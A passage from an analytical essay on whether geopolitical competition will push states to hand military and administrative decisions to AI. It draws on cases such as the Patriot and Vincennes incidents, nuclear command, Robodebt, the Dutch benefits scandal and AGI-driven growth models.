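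Their view of the technology is dated. In 2020 they described recent progress in AI as better prediction, not automation of the human mind. AI agents now write software, plan long tasks and weigh competing instructions, so the line between prediction and judgement is harder to draw. But part of their case does not depend on what AI can do. Someone has to decide what a war is for and how much harm to civilians is acceptable, and a government that left those choices to a machine would give up control over its aims as well as the work of pursuing them.

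### Whether commanders will use weapons they cannot trust

Horowitz makes a simpler objection, that militaries want weapons that work. An unreliable weapon may kill the people using it, so commanders have a strong reason to reject it. He thinks this makes a rogue swarm of drones less likely, at least in the United States, where someone would have to activate the swarm and answer for what it did.

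Friendly fire kills a force's own side, and the whole force suffers when airmen cannot trust their own defences. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. CNAS notes that the Patriot's automation played a role in both incidents. Between the two, an American F-16 pilot whose warning system detected a Patriot radar fired a missile at the radar and damaged it.

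The US Navy had learned the opposite lesson in 1987, when an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx gun never fired. The captain explained in the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says* that the crew normally kept it in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at harmless low-flying aircraft. Slow human decisions were only part of the problem. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* describes how the crew could not find the captain when they called him, and how a lookout's warning of an incoming missile never reached the officer in charge of weapons.

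A short calculation shows when automatic fire is worth the risk. Suppose automatic fire stops 90% of missiles and waiting for approval stops 50%. Suppose also that automatic fire wrongly shoots at 2% of harmless aircraft and a crew shoots at 0.5%. Count a hit on the ship as 100 deaths and the loss of a friendly fighter as 2. If *p* is the share of approaching objects that are missiles, automatic fire is better when:

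0.4 × 100 × *p* > 0.015 × 2 × (1 − *p*)

This holds when more than about one object in 1,300 is a missile, or about one in 14 if the harmless aircraft are airliners with 200 people aboard. By these figures, a captain should use automatic fire when under regular missile attack in a closed area, but not when sailing among airliners in peacetime. The speed argument therefore favours letting captains turn automatic fire on or off as the danger changes.

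People make fatal mistakes too. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's computer system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew believed it was descending. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired by mistake on an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, CBS News reported. Concern for reliability now restrains commanders from delegating to automated weapons, but it will give them a reason to delegate if those weapons come to make fewer such errors than tired crews.

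Human approval also protects less than it seems to when people trust the machine too much, so an army might require approval and still gain little safety from it. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people monitored a set of instruments. People with no automated aid did better than people with a very reliable but imperfect one. Those with the aid missed events that it had missed, and followed its advice when other instruments contradicted it.

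Armies can also distrust a weapon that works. In the American Civil War, Union generals were slow to adopt rifles that loaded from the rear, and Horowitz cites research suggesting that this hurt their army's performance. He expects similar "trust gaps" with AI after early accidents. The Union still won because it had more men, money and industry, so a disadvantage in weapons may not decide the outcome of a war.

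### Nuclear command under time pressure

If competition reliably forced states to take people out of military decisions, it should have done so in nuclear command above all, because leaders have so little time to respond. A missile launched from Russia reaches the United States in about half an hour, and one launched from a nearby submarine can arrive in 10 to 15 minutes. An attack might also kill the leaders who would order a response.

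In the 1950s, competition with the Soviet Union led the United States to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons, though to people rather than machines. President Dwight Eisenhower secretly authorised certain commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in an emergency if they could not reach him. The authority first covered air defence and by the end of 1959 included some retaliation against the Soviet Union.

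From the 1960s the United States tightened control of its nuclear weapons, even though missiles had cut the warning time for an attack from hours, when the threat was bombers, to minutes. In 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered electronic locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that troops could not use them without a code from higher authority. Commanders worried that the locks would delay a response. The Navy's submarines went without comparable locks until the 1990s, partly because a submarine might be unable to receive a code.

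American leaders could tighten control because they changed their forces to give themselves more time. Submarines hidden at sea could retaliate days after an attack, so a president did not have to launch before the first missiles landed. Horowitz argues that the more confident a state is that its weapons would survive a first strike, the less reason it has to take risks with AI in nuclear command. He therefore thinks North Korea or Pakistan may be more tempted by automation than the United States is.

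The Soviet Union went further towards automation with Perimeter, also known as the dead hand. Accounts differ, but according to most of those Horowitz cites, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and could not get a response from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that transmitted the launch order. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) reports that Soviet designers had considered a version with no people in it, but that the leadership chose one that left the final decision to officers in a bunker.

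The United States faced the same danger. Instead of copying Perimeter, it kept a general in the air at all times from 1961 to 1990, in an aircraft that could send launch orders if headquarters on the ground were destroyed. Britain's prime ministers still write sealed letters telling submarine captains what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. For decades, these close rivals and allies have used quite different degrees of automation to protect their ability to retaliate.

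Keeping a person in the system proved valuable in September 1983, when Soviet satellites reported an American missile attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that it was a malfunction. With two seconds instead of minutes to consider the warning, he could have done little except accept or reject what the screen showed.

The nuclear case counts against the claim that time pressure forces states to remove people from military decisions. But no two nuclear states have fought a nuclear war, so no state has lost one because it decided more slowly. Washington and Moscow may also have kept people in charge because a mistaken launch would have been catastrophic, whereas a mistaken drone strike seldom threatens the state that launched it. States that keep people in charge of nuclear weapons may therefore not do the same for conventional ones.

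AI could also renew the pressure to delegate launch decisions by helping an enemy find submarines and mobile missiles. Horowitz doubts this will be easy. An attacker would have to track all the mobile launchers at once and hit them before they moved, and would need enormous numbers of quiet, long-lasting sensors to track submarines. If he is wrong, vulnerable states would have a strong reason to delegate, though they could also hide their weapons better or build more of them.

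### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US government punished Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, for trying to limit the military's use of it. Anthropic had begun supplying American defence and intelligence agencies through the software company Palantir in late 2024. In July 2025 it announced a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, according to *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*. Anthropic then sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger national security.

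Courts have disagreed about the government's action. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

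The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic appears at first to show competition forcing a state to remove limits on its use of AI. In his January memorandum on the AI race, Hegseth told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. A company that refused could expect a competitor to take its place. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon as the dispute reached a crisis point.

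But the Pentagon's decision was not a response to an enemy's success with autonomous weapons. Horowitz told Schneider that, as far as he knew, the department was not trying to build autonomous weapons with models like Claude, and that Anthropic was probably right that such models were not ready for the task. He called the dispute needless because it concerned a request the Pentagon might make in future. The government also refused the limit on surveillance of Americans, though such surveillance is unrelated to the speed of weapons. OpenAI said that its agreement barred mass domestic surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force, so the Pentagon seems to have objected mainly to a supplier enforcing such limits.

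The dispute is therefore better evidence of deliberate choice than of compulsion. Officials wanted the state, not a company, to decide how the military uses AI, and a government might want that even without rivals. Their belief in a race with China probably made them less willing to compromise. But they were acting on a forecast, since neither country had yet shown in battle that an army that dropped human approval would beat one that kept it.

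## Whether competition reaches government administration

A navy that waits too long for approval may lose a ship within minutes, but no enemy gains directly when a tax office takes an extra month to process a return. Competition between states could push officials out of civil administration only indirectly, and only under three conditions. AI would have to make a government better at raising money or promoting growth, the government would have to turn that gain into power abroad, and much of the gain would have to be lost if officials stayed in charge.

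### From a better tax office to a stronger army

Competition seems most likely to reach administration through taxation, since Tilly showed that war and taxes grew together in Europe. The Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, projected that people and companies would never pay about $606 billion of the tax they owed for 2022. If AI recovered a quarter of that, the federal government would gain about $150 billion a year, or about 2.4% of what it spent in 2022. The military budget would also rise by 2.4% if defence received its usual share, or by about a fifth if defence received all of it. A rival would notice the larger increase, but voters would probably want some of the money for pensions, health care or lower taxes.

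A state could collect the money without removing officials. Suppose software picks out doubtful tax returns, and an examiner who costs $100 an hour spends four hours checking each one. If the average check recovers $5,000, the examiner's time costs $400, or 8% of the revenue. Delegation helps in this case, as the second premise requires, but keeping a person in charge gives up little of the gain, so the third premise fails.

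Economic growth is a slower way for a state to gain power. If better permitting, courts and public services added 0.2 percentage points to growth every year, the economy would be about 4% larger after 20 years than without them. Estonia has one of the most digital governments in the world, and claims that electronic signatures alone save it about 2% of national income a year. It still relies on NATO for protection from Russia, whose economy is about fifty times larger.

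Administration affects military strength most directly in wartime. In May 2024 Ukraine launched Reserve+, an app that let men of military age update their records without visiting a recruitment office, and millions did so within two months. An accurate register helps an army identify the people it can call up, but doesn't train them or make them willing to fight. A long war can also leave a government short of officials, and it might hand their work to AI. Kempkey and colleagues think the danger of doing so could shrink or even reverse if AI helped the remaining officials instead.

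In other areas of government the connection to power is usually weaker than in taxation.

| Function | What AI could improve | How that could add to power | What keeping an official costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxation | Finding unpaid tax | More money, if the government spends it on power | Staff time on each case |
| Welfare | Faster payments, less fraud | Small savings for other uses | Staff time and some delay |
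| Procurement | Cheaper contracts, less bribery | Directly for weapons, hardly at all for office furniture | Days, on contracts that last for years |
| Regulation | Faster permits and inspections | Growth over decades | Usually days or weeks |
| Lawmaking | Faster drafting | Very indirectly | Months, mostly spent settling disagreements |

A few decisions in financial regulation are as urgent as those in ship defence. On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, too fast for officials to investigate. American exchanges now halt trading automatically for 15 minutes if the main share index falls 7% in a day. People set this limit in advance, and the pause gives them time to decide what to do next.

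In lawmaking, people would have to give up much more to gain speed. The United Arab Emirates announced in April 2025 that it would use AI to help write and amend laws, and expected this to speed up lawmaking by 70%. Suppose a bill takes a year to pass, including three months of drafting, and AI cuts the drafting time by 70%. That saves about two months. Bypassing parliament could save most of the other nine months, but parliament uses that time to find out who objects and to bargain with them.

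### Why other states rarely punish a slow ministry

Italy has been a leading industrial country for decades despite very slow courts. In 2018 a civil case that went through all three levels took about seven years on average. Such delays probably made Italy poorer, because firms are reluctant to lend or invest where they can't quickly enforce a contract. But Italy's neighbours had no obvious way to exploit the delays, and its allies protected it regardless. A state's power depends on its population, industry, geography and alliances as well as on hundreds of public bodies, so competition between states puts little selection pressure on any one body.

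After 2009, foreign creditors rather than military rivals punished Greece for poor administration. Greece had collected taxes badly for years and understated its deficit. Other euro countries and the International Monetary Fund lent it money when it could no longer borrow from investors, on condition that it reformed. Its tax administration became an independent authority in 2017. The lenders wanted it to be free of political interference, and officials remained in charge.

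Competition for investment puts steadier pressure on governments. The average corporate tax rate across the countries and territories that the OECD tracks fell from 28% in 2000 to about 21% in 2024, partly because governments feared that companies would move. Governments could compete in the same way over how quickly they issue permits, and an investor who gets a reliable answer in two days has little reason to care whether an official approved it. *UAE's agentic AI push could turn government into engine of economic speed* (Ibrahim, 2026) cites industry experts who think that faster and more predictable government could give the UAE an economic advantage.

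### Reasons to automate without a rival

Budgets and staff shortages push governments towards automation even without pressure from foreign rivals. The IRS lost about a quarter of its staff in the first half of 2025 because the Trump administration cut the federal workforce. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested that AI could help maintain tax collection.

Some leaders also want more control over their own population. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja and colleagues, found that unrest led local governments in China to buy more facial-recognition AI, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. *Gradual Disempowerment* adds that officials can take bribes, build their own power bases or refuse orders, while AI that a leader fully controls would do none of these. A leader could want such a system even without competition from other states.

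US agencies are reporting many more uses of AI, but they have delegated less to it than the totals imply. They listed 3,611 uses for 2025, up 105% from 1,757 a year earlier, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). FedScoop notes that most were still pilots or not yet in use. NASA reported 425, about 24 times as many as before, and without it the increase would have been roughly 80%.

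GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the IRS gave no information on how it would benefit from more than a quarter of the AI uses it listed. An agency that adopted AI mainly to stay competitive would have a strong reason to find out whether it worked.

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* notes that both the Trump and Biden administrations cited national competitiveness and security as reasons for federal AI, along with better services and better use of data. This mix of motives makes it hard to tell whether rivalry with other states changed any particular decision. Suppliers also have an interest in adoption, because they sell the software whatever reason a government gives.

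### Who decides in three current programmes

The UAE made the boldest promise in April 2026, when its government announced that AI agents would run half of federal sectors, services and operations within two years, with "autonomous execution and decision-making". Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* lists lower costs, higher productivity and faster services as the aims. The government will assess ministers partly on how quickly they adopt the technology, so a minister has a personal reason to automate even if the ministry already works well.

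The first agents do less than the announcement suggested. The four launched in May help staff with procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support, according to the Government of Dubai's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat showcasing projects* (2026). None of the descriptions gives an agent the final decision on a contract or tax bill. Noqta's *UAE Starts the Clock on Agentic Government* (2026) reported that officials began the next phase in August under the principle "human leads, AI enables". The announcements in April and May did not set out how a citizen could challenge an agent's work or which official could overrule it.

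The UAE's minister for AI, Omar Sultan Al Olama, appealed to competition, warning that governments that fall behind risk a widening capability gap. But he also spoke of topping international rankings of governance and competitiveness, which is closer to a contest for prestige. Iran is a dangerous neighbour for the UAE, but none of the four agents would do much to defend against it.

Albania's AI minister, Diella, has even less authority. The constitution requires ministers to be natural persons, and in October 2025 there was no evidence that Diella made real decisions, according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). The government has since planned a larger role for Diella in procurement, where it would oversee technical specifications, price ceilings and the evaluation of bids, but people would still make the decisions. The Media and Information Agency's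 *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* shows that the government was only ready to begin building the system when Prime Minister Edi Rama presented the plan.

Diella could still affect decisions without having the final say. EUISS (2025), the European Union's security research institute, points out that it would sort, rank and frame the information officials see, so many small choices would be made without direct political oversight. People can also corrupt the process by influencing whoever builds or buys the software. In September 2026 the agency that developed Diella was under investigation for alleged bid rigging, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026).

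Albania's main foreign incentive is the prospect of joining the EU, which it hopes to be ready for by 2027. It is also using AI to translate thousands of pages of EU law and incorporate them into its own law. This outside pressure favours human control, because joining would mean adopting the EU's rules on AI oversight.

The American programme, WISeR, applies to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. Medicare seldom used to require doctors to get approval before treating a patient, but since January 2026 patients in six states have needed it for more than a dozen procedures that the government considers prone to waste or fraud. Private companies review the requests with the help of AI. CMS (2025), the agency that runs Medicare, requires a licensed clinician to make the final decision whenever a company refuses a request.

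The companies have a financial reason to refuse requests because they receive a share of the money Medicare saves, although they lose their payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal. In May 2026, GAO concluded that the document launching WISeR effectively transferred authority over certain claims to the companies, according to *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson 2026). Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program's Lack of Details Worries Critics* reports that each company uses its own undisclosed algorithm, so the same request might get different answers in different states.

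By March the government had challenged four of the six companies over problems such as backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable refusals. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the company was supposed to decide within three. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes widespread delays and reports of harm to patients, based on about 1,000 pages of government records. Hanson notes that a later batch of official letters does not show that patients lost care they needed.

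Congress could end WISeR, but in July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against considering a resolution to repeal it. A Republican-led House committee had approved a ban on funding it a month earlier, but that bill stalled. The debate is about waste, patients' access to care and the companies' incentives. There is no obvious gain for a foreign government whether WISeR continues or ends.

### Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal

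Australia's Robodebt scheme began as a pilot in 2015 and used simple arithmetic to look for benefit overpayments. The tax office knew how much each person earned in a year, but benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight. The scheme divided annual earnings by 26 and often treated the result as the person's earnings in every fortnight.

Suppose a man earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost his job and correctly claimed A$500 a fortnight in benefits for the second half. Robodebt's method would spread his earnings over the whole year, as if he had earned A$1,000 every fortnight. If benefits fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, it would calculate that he had been overpaid A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights he was out of work. He would get a bill for A$5,850, although he owed nothing.

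Before Robodebt, officials investigated about 20,000 such cases a year. At its peak, the scheme started about 20,000 a week and left people to prove that they did not owe the money. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that income averaging alone could not establish a debt. The Federal Court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of it. Ministers had expected the scheme to save billions, but a royal commission reported in 2023 that it had cost about A$565 million more than it saved.

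In the Netherlands, officials reviewed benefit applications that software had flagged, but their review failed to protect families. Between about 2005 and 2019 the tax authority wrongly accused at least 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. From 2013 it used software to score applications for risk, and the software counted lack of Dutch citizenship as a risk factor. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores, but Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that they were not told why a score was high.

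The software was only part of the problem. Under a strict interpretation of the law, parents who made a small mistake could have to repay a whole year's benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. Judges accepted this interpretation until 2019. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021 and offered each affected parent at least €30,000. It has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

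Both governments stopped the practices without visibly losing ground to another state, as they should have if competition between states had made these forms of automation necessary. Court cases forced the change in Australia, and journalists, parents and members of parliament forced it in the Netherlands. The pressure to automate came from wanting to save money and catch fraud, and domestic institutions eventually overcame it.

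These reversals came late, and they may not show what would happen with more capable AI. Robodebt ran for about four years, and many Dutch families waited far longer for help. Both agencies still had staff who could do the work in other ways. The victims could also show that the bills were wrong, which would be harder if AI made fewer and less obvious mistakes. These cases also came to light, whereas a system that wrongly denied a few dollars to millions of people might never face a major lawsuit.

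### Whether governments will still need their citizens

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could reduce people's influence over government even if it administered benefits and taxes accurately. Citizens influence the state openly through elections and public consultations, and less visibly because the state depends on their taxes and their work in the economy, civil service, army and police. This dependence gives rulers reasons to educate people, keep them reasonably satisfied and sometimes give them political rights.

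AI could weaken all of these reasons at once. If machines did most of the work, taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on wages. Automated surveillance and weapons would reduce a ruler's need for police and soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI also drafted and interpreted laws, citizens might need another AI to understand their own rights. Elections could continue, but the government would risk less by ignoring the results.

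Kulveit and colleagues add that the obvious remedy, taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, could make this worse. The payments would protect people from poverty, but citizens who once funded the state would then depend on it for money, and the state would gain influence over them.

They compare such a government to a rentier state, which lives mainly on income from oil or other resources, so it has less need to tax its people. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, makes the same comparison and calls for introducing the tax before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. Its claim that most people in Saudi Arabia, Oman and Venezuela live in abject poverty goes too far. Saudi and Omani citizens receive free health care and many have government jobs, but they cannot vote their rulers out, so the comparison is more convincing as a warning about political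 power than about poverty.

Researchers disagree about whether oil causes authoritarian rule. Michael Ross found in *The Oil Curse* (2012) that oil had made authoritarian governments more likely to survive, particularly since about 1980. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied a longer period in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no general tendency for growing resource income to make countries less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore protect citizens when the state needs less of their money, but Norway still taxes wages and needs Norwegians to work.

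### Mass armies and political rights

Military service is the best test of the argument, because states' need for soldiers has risen and fallen. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage collected figures on the armies of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. They found that railways made much larger armies possible in the nineteenth century, because trains could move and supply them. In the late twentieth century, missiles and other accurate long-range weapons made mass armies less useful. They found little evidence that the French Revolution marked a turning point in the share of their population that states mobilised.

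Their study explains the size of armies but not the spread of voting rights. In *Forged Through Fire* (2016), John Ferejohn and Frances Rosenbluth use cases from ancient Athens to the twentieth century to argue that rulers who needed large numbers of ordinary people to fight often had to give them political rights in return. Athens relied on poor citizens to row its warships, and those citizens gained unusual power. Rulers who could pay mercenaries had less reason to grant such rights.

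Britain fits this account well. About 40% of British men could not vote before the First World War, and many of them served in the war. A 1918 law gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and most women over 30, increasing the electorate from about 8 million to 21 million.

Other countries fit less well. Russia mobilised about 15 million men in the same war and soon became a dictatorship. Denmark, which stayed neutral, gave women the vote in 1915, while Switzerland required men to serve but did not let women vote in national elections until 1971. Ferejohn and Rosenbluth can explain some exceptions, since neutral countries also feared invasion and kept conscript armies. But they rely on selected cases. Industrial growth, labour movements and ideas about equality encouraged wider voting rights during the same period.

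The end of mass armies is harder to reconcile with the strongest version of the argument. The United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973, France phased out conscription around 2000 and Germany suspended it in 2011. None of them took the vote away from the men it no longer needed as soldiers. The number of democracies also rose sharply from the mid-1970s to the end of the century, when most great powers needed fewer soldiers. Even if military need helps people win rights, they may not depend on it to keep them.

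Kulveit and colleagues could answer that those governments still needed their citizens as workers and taxpayers, and that AI could end all three forms of dependence together. No modern state has been in that position, so there is no direct historical test. Pensioners are the closest example. They do little paid work and do not serve in the army, yet politicians are careful not to offend them because they vote in large numbers. But pensioners have working children and live in states whose police and officials are human, so they might lose their influence if nobody's work were necessary.

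### How much rivalry adds

Kulveit and colleagues give three incentives for states to adopt AI: geopolitical competition, efficiency and control. The last two would exist even if a single government ruled the world, since it could still replace its clerks with AI to save money, or its police to reduce the risk of revolt. Their argument therefore does not depend on neorealism, and evidence that states die slowly or imitate each other poorly would not refute it.

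None of these governments needed a foreign rival to start automating. WISeR and Robodebt were meant to save money, and the Dutch tax authority wanted to catch fraud. Albania also wants to join the EU, and the UAE wants a cheaper government and international prestige. Fear of falling behind may have made the UAE's timetable more ambitious, but so far it has not led to an AI agent with published authority to overrule an official. For everyday administration, competition between states seems to add little to the domestic reasons for automation.

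Competition could put more pressure on governments that get their tax revenue from AI. If a country taxed AI heavily to support its citizens, or required human approval for its use, companies might move their data centres to countries with lower taxes and looser rules. Governments that wanted to keep people in charge would have to accept a smaller economy or agree on common rules. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum corporate tax of 15%, which suggests such agreement is possible. But implementation has been slow and incomplete, and the United States later secured exemptions for its own companies.

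AI could also remove a benefit that rivalry has sometimes brought ordinary people. If Ferejohn and Rosenbluth are right, rulers who feared a foreign enemy had to bargain with the people they needed to fight it, as Hui found in ancient China. A ruler with automated factories and weapons could face the same enemy without bargaining. Foreign competition would then no longer protect citizens, even if it had not caused their government to automate.

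## Whether AI could make competition decisive

Competition between states has usually taken decades or centuries to change how they fight and govern. History therefore gives little support to the fifth premise, that human control will disappear faster than states can decide or agree to keep it. But history may be a poor guide if AI lets one state pull ahead of the others faster than any earlier technology did.

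This would be unequal growth, in which no state has to disappear. The formula for elimination works here too, with a gap in growth rates replacing the gap in death rates:

faster state ÷ slower state after *t* years = (faster ÷ slower at the start) × e^(*gt*)

Here *g* is the gap in yearly growth, so a gap of 2 percentage points is 0.02. Suppose the faster state starts with 10% of the two rivals' combined power. Reaching 90% takes it about 220 years at a gap of 2 points and about 15 years at a gap of 30 points. If the rivals start equal, reaching 90% takes half as long in each case.

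A 2-point gap in annual growth is close to what the industrial revolution produced. Assadi estimates that the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%. If that took 150 years, Britain's economy grew about 1.9 points a year faster than the rest of the world's. China had a larger lead between 1980 and 2010, when its economy grew roughly seven points a year faster than the American one, but it was behind and could copy existing technology. No large state has sustained a 30-point lead in growth for years.

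### How one country might outgrow the rest

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), an essay he calls speculative, Tom Davidson describes how such a gap could arise. He asks whether economic growth alone could give a country a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all the others. He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all human work, and robots that can do the physical part of it.

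Two economies that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. Davidson expects AGI to change this, because a country could spend its output on more AI and robots, which would produce more output. Growth would speed up as an economy got larger, so the larger of two economies would also grow faster. He uses this equation:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

*Y*₀ is output at the start and *k* is a constant. At any moment, the growth rate is *k* times current output. The table takes two states with outputs of 60 and 40 and sets *k* at 0.0005, so they initially grow at 3% and 2% a year.

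| Year | Larger state's output | Smaller state's output | Larger state's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 32 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

By year 32 the larger state is growing at 75% a year and the smaller at less than 6%. The equation gives infinite output just over a year later, so actual growth would have to slow before then. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

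Trade makes it harder for one country to get ahead. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If the other countries trade with one another, their combined economy is three times as large and would outgrow the American one. A country or trading bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before this kind of growth lets it outgrow the rest of the world. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

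Assadi goes further and suggests that an acceleration like Britain's might take a country from 15% of world output to 95%. His figures for Britain don't support that. They imply that British output rose about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world's, and the same rise would take a country from 15% to about 76%.

A country trying to outgrow the rest would also need to replace foreign suppliers, and no country can make advanced chips alone. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output by two-thirds. In that case, a leading country with more than half of world output would keep its share, and might accept the loss if its economy was about to start doubling every year. It could also threaten to stop trading to get better terms.

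Davidson is most persuaded by the objection that other countries would copy the leader. AGI would be most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States, so American companies would compete to sell their AI abroad. This AI might teach workers in a German factory to build better robots, which would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block profitable sales by its own companies, and China might win their customers. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks it most likely that the United States and its allies would do this as a bloc, extending today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian states.

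Members of such a bloc would have a reason to hesitate. If countries with 51% of world output leave the other 49% behind, a smaller group within the bloc could later do the same to its partners. Davidson thinks a shared ideology might hold the bloc together.

A reader of the LessWrong forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thought that copying would become harder once AI did the research, because no human employee would know the secrets and no human spy could join the team. That might protect the designs, but rivals could still buy a robot and take it apart, which Davidson considers almost impossible to prevent.

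### Whether the leading AI developers are pulling away

The best public evidence on whether AI speeds up its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had a small team examine the company for eleven weeks. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

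The estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's main estimate as 1.9 times the old pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR compared Anthropic with its own past, so the result doesn't show that Anthropic is increasing its lead over competitors, who may be speeding up just as much. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, but this may not mean that Anthropic is speeding up more than the others. METR gave other possible explanations, for example that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. The acceleration also extends beyond one company. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of it on three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to reasoning models.

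Followers are still close behind the leading AI developers. Companies publish the files of "open-weight" models, so anyone with enough computing power can run them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long such models took to match the scores of the best proprietary ones. On 3 December 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The gap may be wider in hacking, where Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, ranks GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open-weight model.

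When a follower stays a fixed time behind, the leader's advantage is limited unless growth is extremely fast. The next table compares two hypothetical economies that are identical except that one reaches each level of output three or six months after the other.

| Time for output to double | Leader's share, follower 3 months behind | Leader's share, follower 6 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | Just over 50% | Just over 50% |
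| 1 year | 54% | 59% |
| 3 months | 67% | 80% |
| 1 month | 89% | 98% |

Davidson estimates that soon after AGI, the world's stock of machines and factories would take about a year to double. At that rate, a six-month lead would give the leader 59% of the combined output, which is far from decisive. He thinks doubling times of a few weeks may eventually be possible, in which case a lead of a few months would be decisive.

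A country whose AI models are only a few months behind can be further behind in computing power. It can download a model in hours and still lack the chips to run millions of copies of it. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. Chinese developers have still built good models that are close behind the leading ones, but the controls may do more to limit how much work those models can do. In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, Williams (2026) suggests that the American strategy of focusing on the most advanced models may be losing ground to cheaper, open ones.

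Companies can also slow copying by keeping secrets. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

### What human control costs in growth

A state could use AI to outgrow its rivals and still keep people in control. Testing whether competition forces states to give up that control therefore requires comparing two automated states, only one of which has given it up. Comparing an automated state with one that hardly uses AI would count all the benefits of automation as benefits of removing people.

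Suppose Norland and Estmark both let AI run their factories and laboratories. Norland gives up human control, and its economy grows by 30% a year. Estmark keeps human control and grows by 29%. If they start out equal, Norland will need about 220 years to hold 90% of their combined power. If keeping control slows Estmark's growth by 15 percentage points instead of one, Norland will need about 15 years.

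Nobody has measured how much human review would slow growth across a whole economy. The effect would probably depend on how long review takes compared with the work itself. If review adds two weeks to projects that otherwise take a year, it might reduce growth from 30% to about 29%. If AI later finishes the same projects in four weeks, a two-week review cuts the pace by a third. Officials could reduce the delay by reviewing only a sample of decisions, or by using other AI systems to find the ones that most need their attention. Review can also raise growth if it prevents expensive mistakes.

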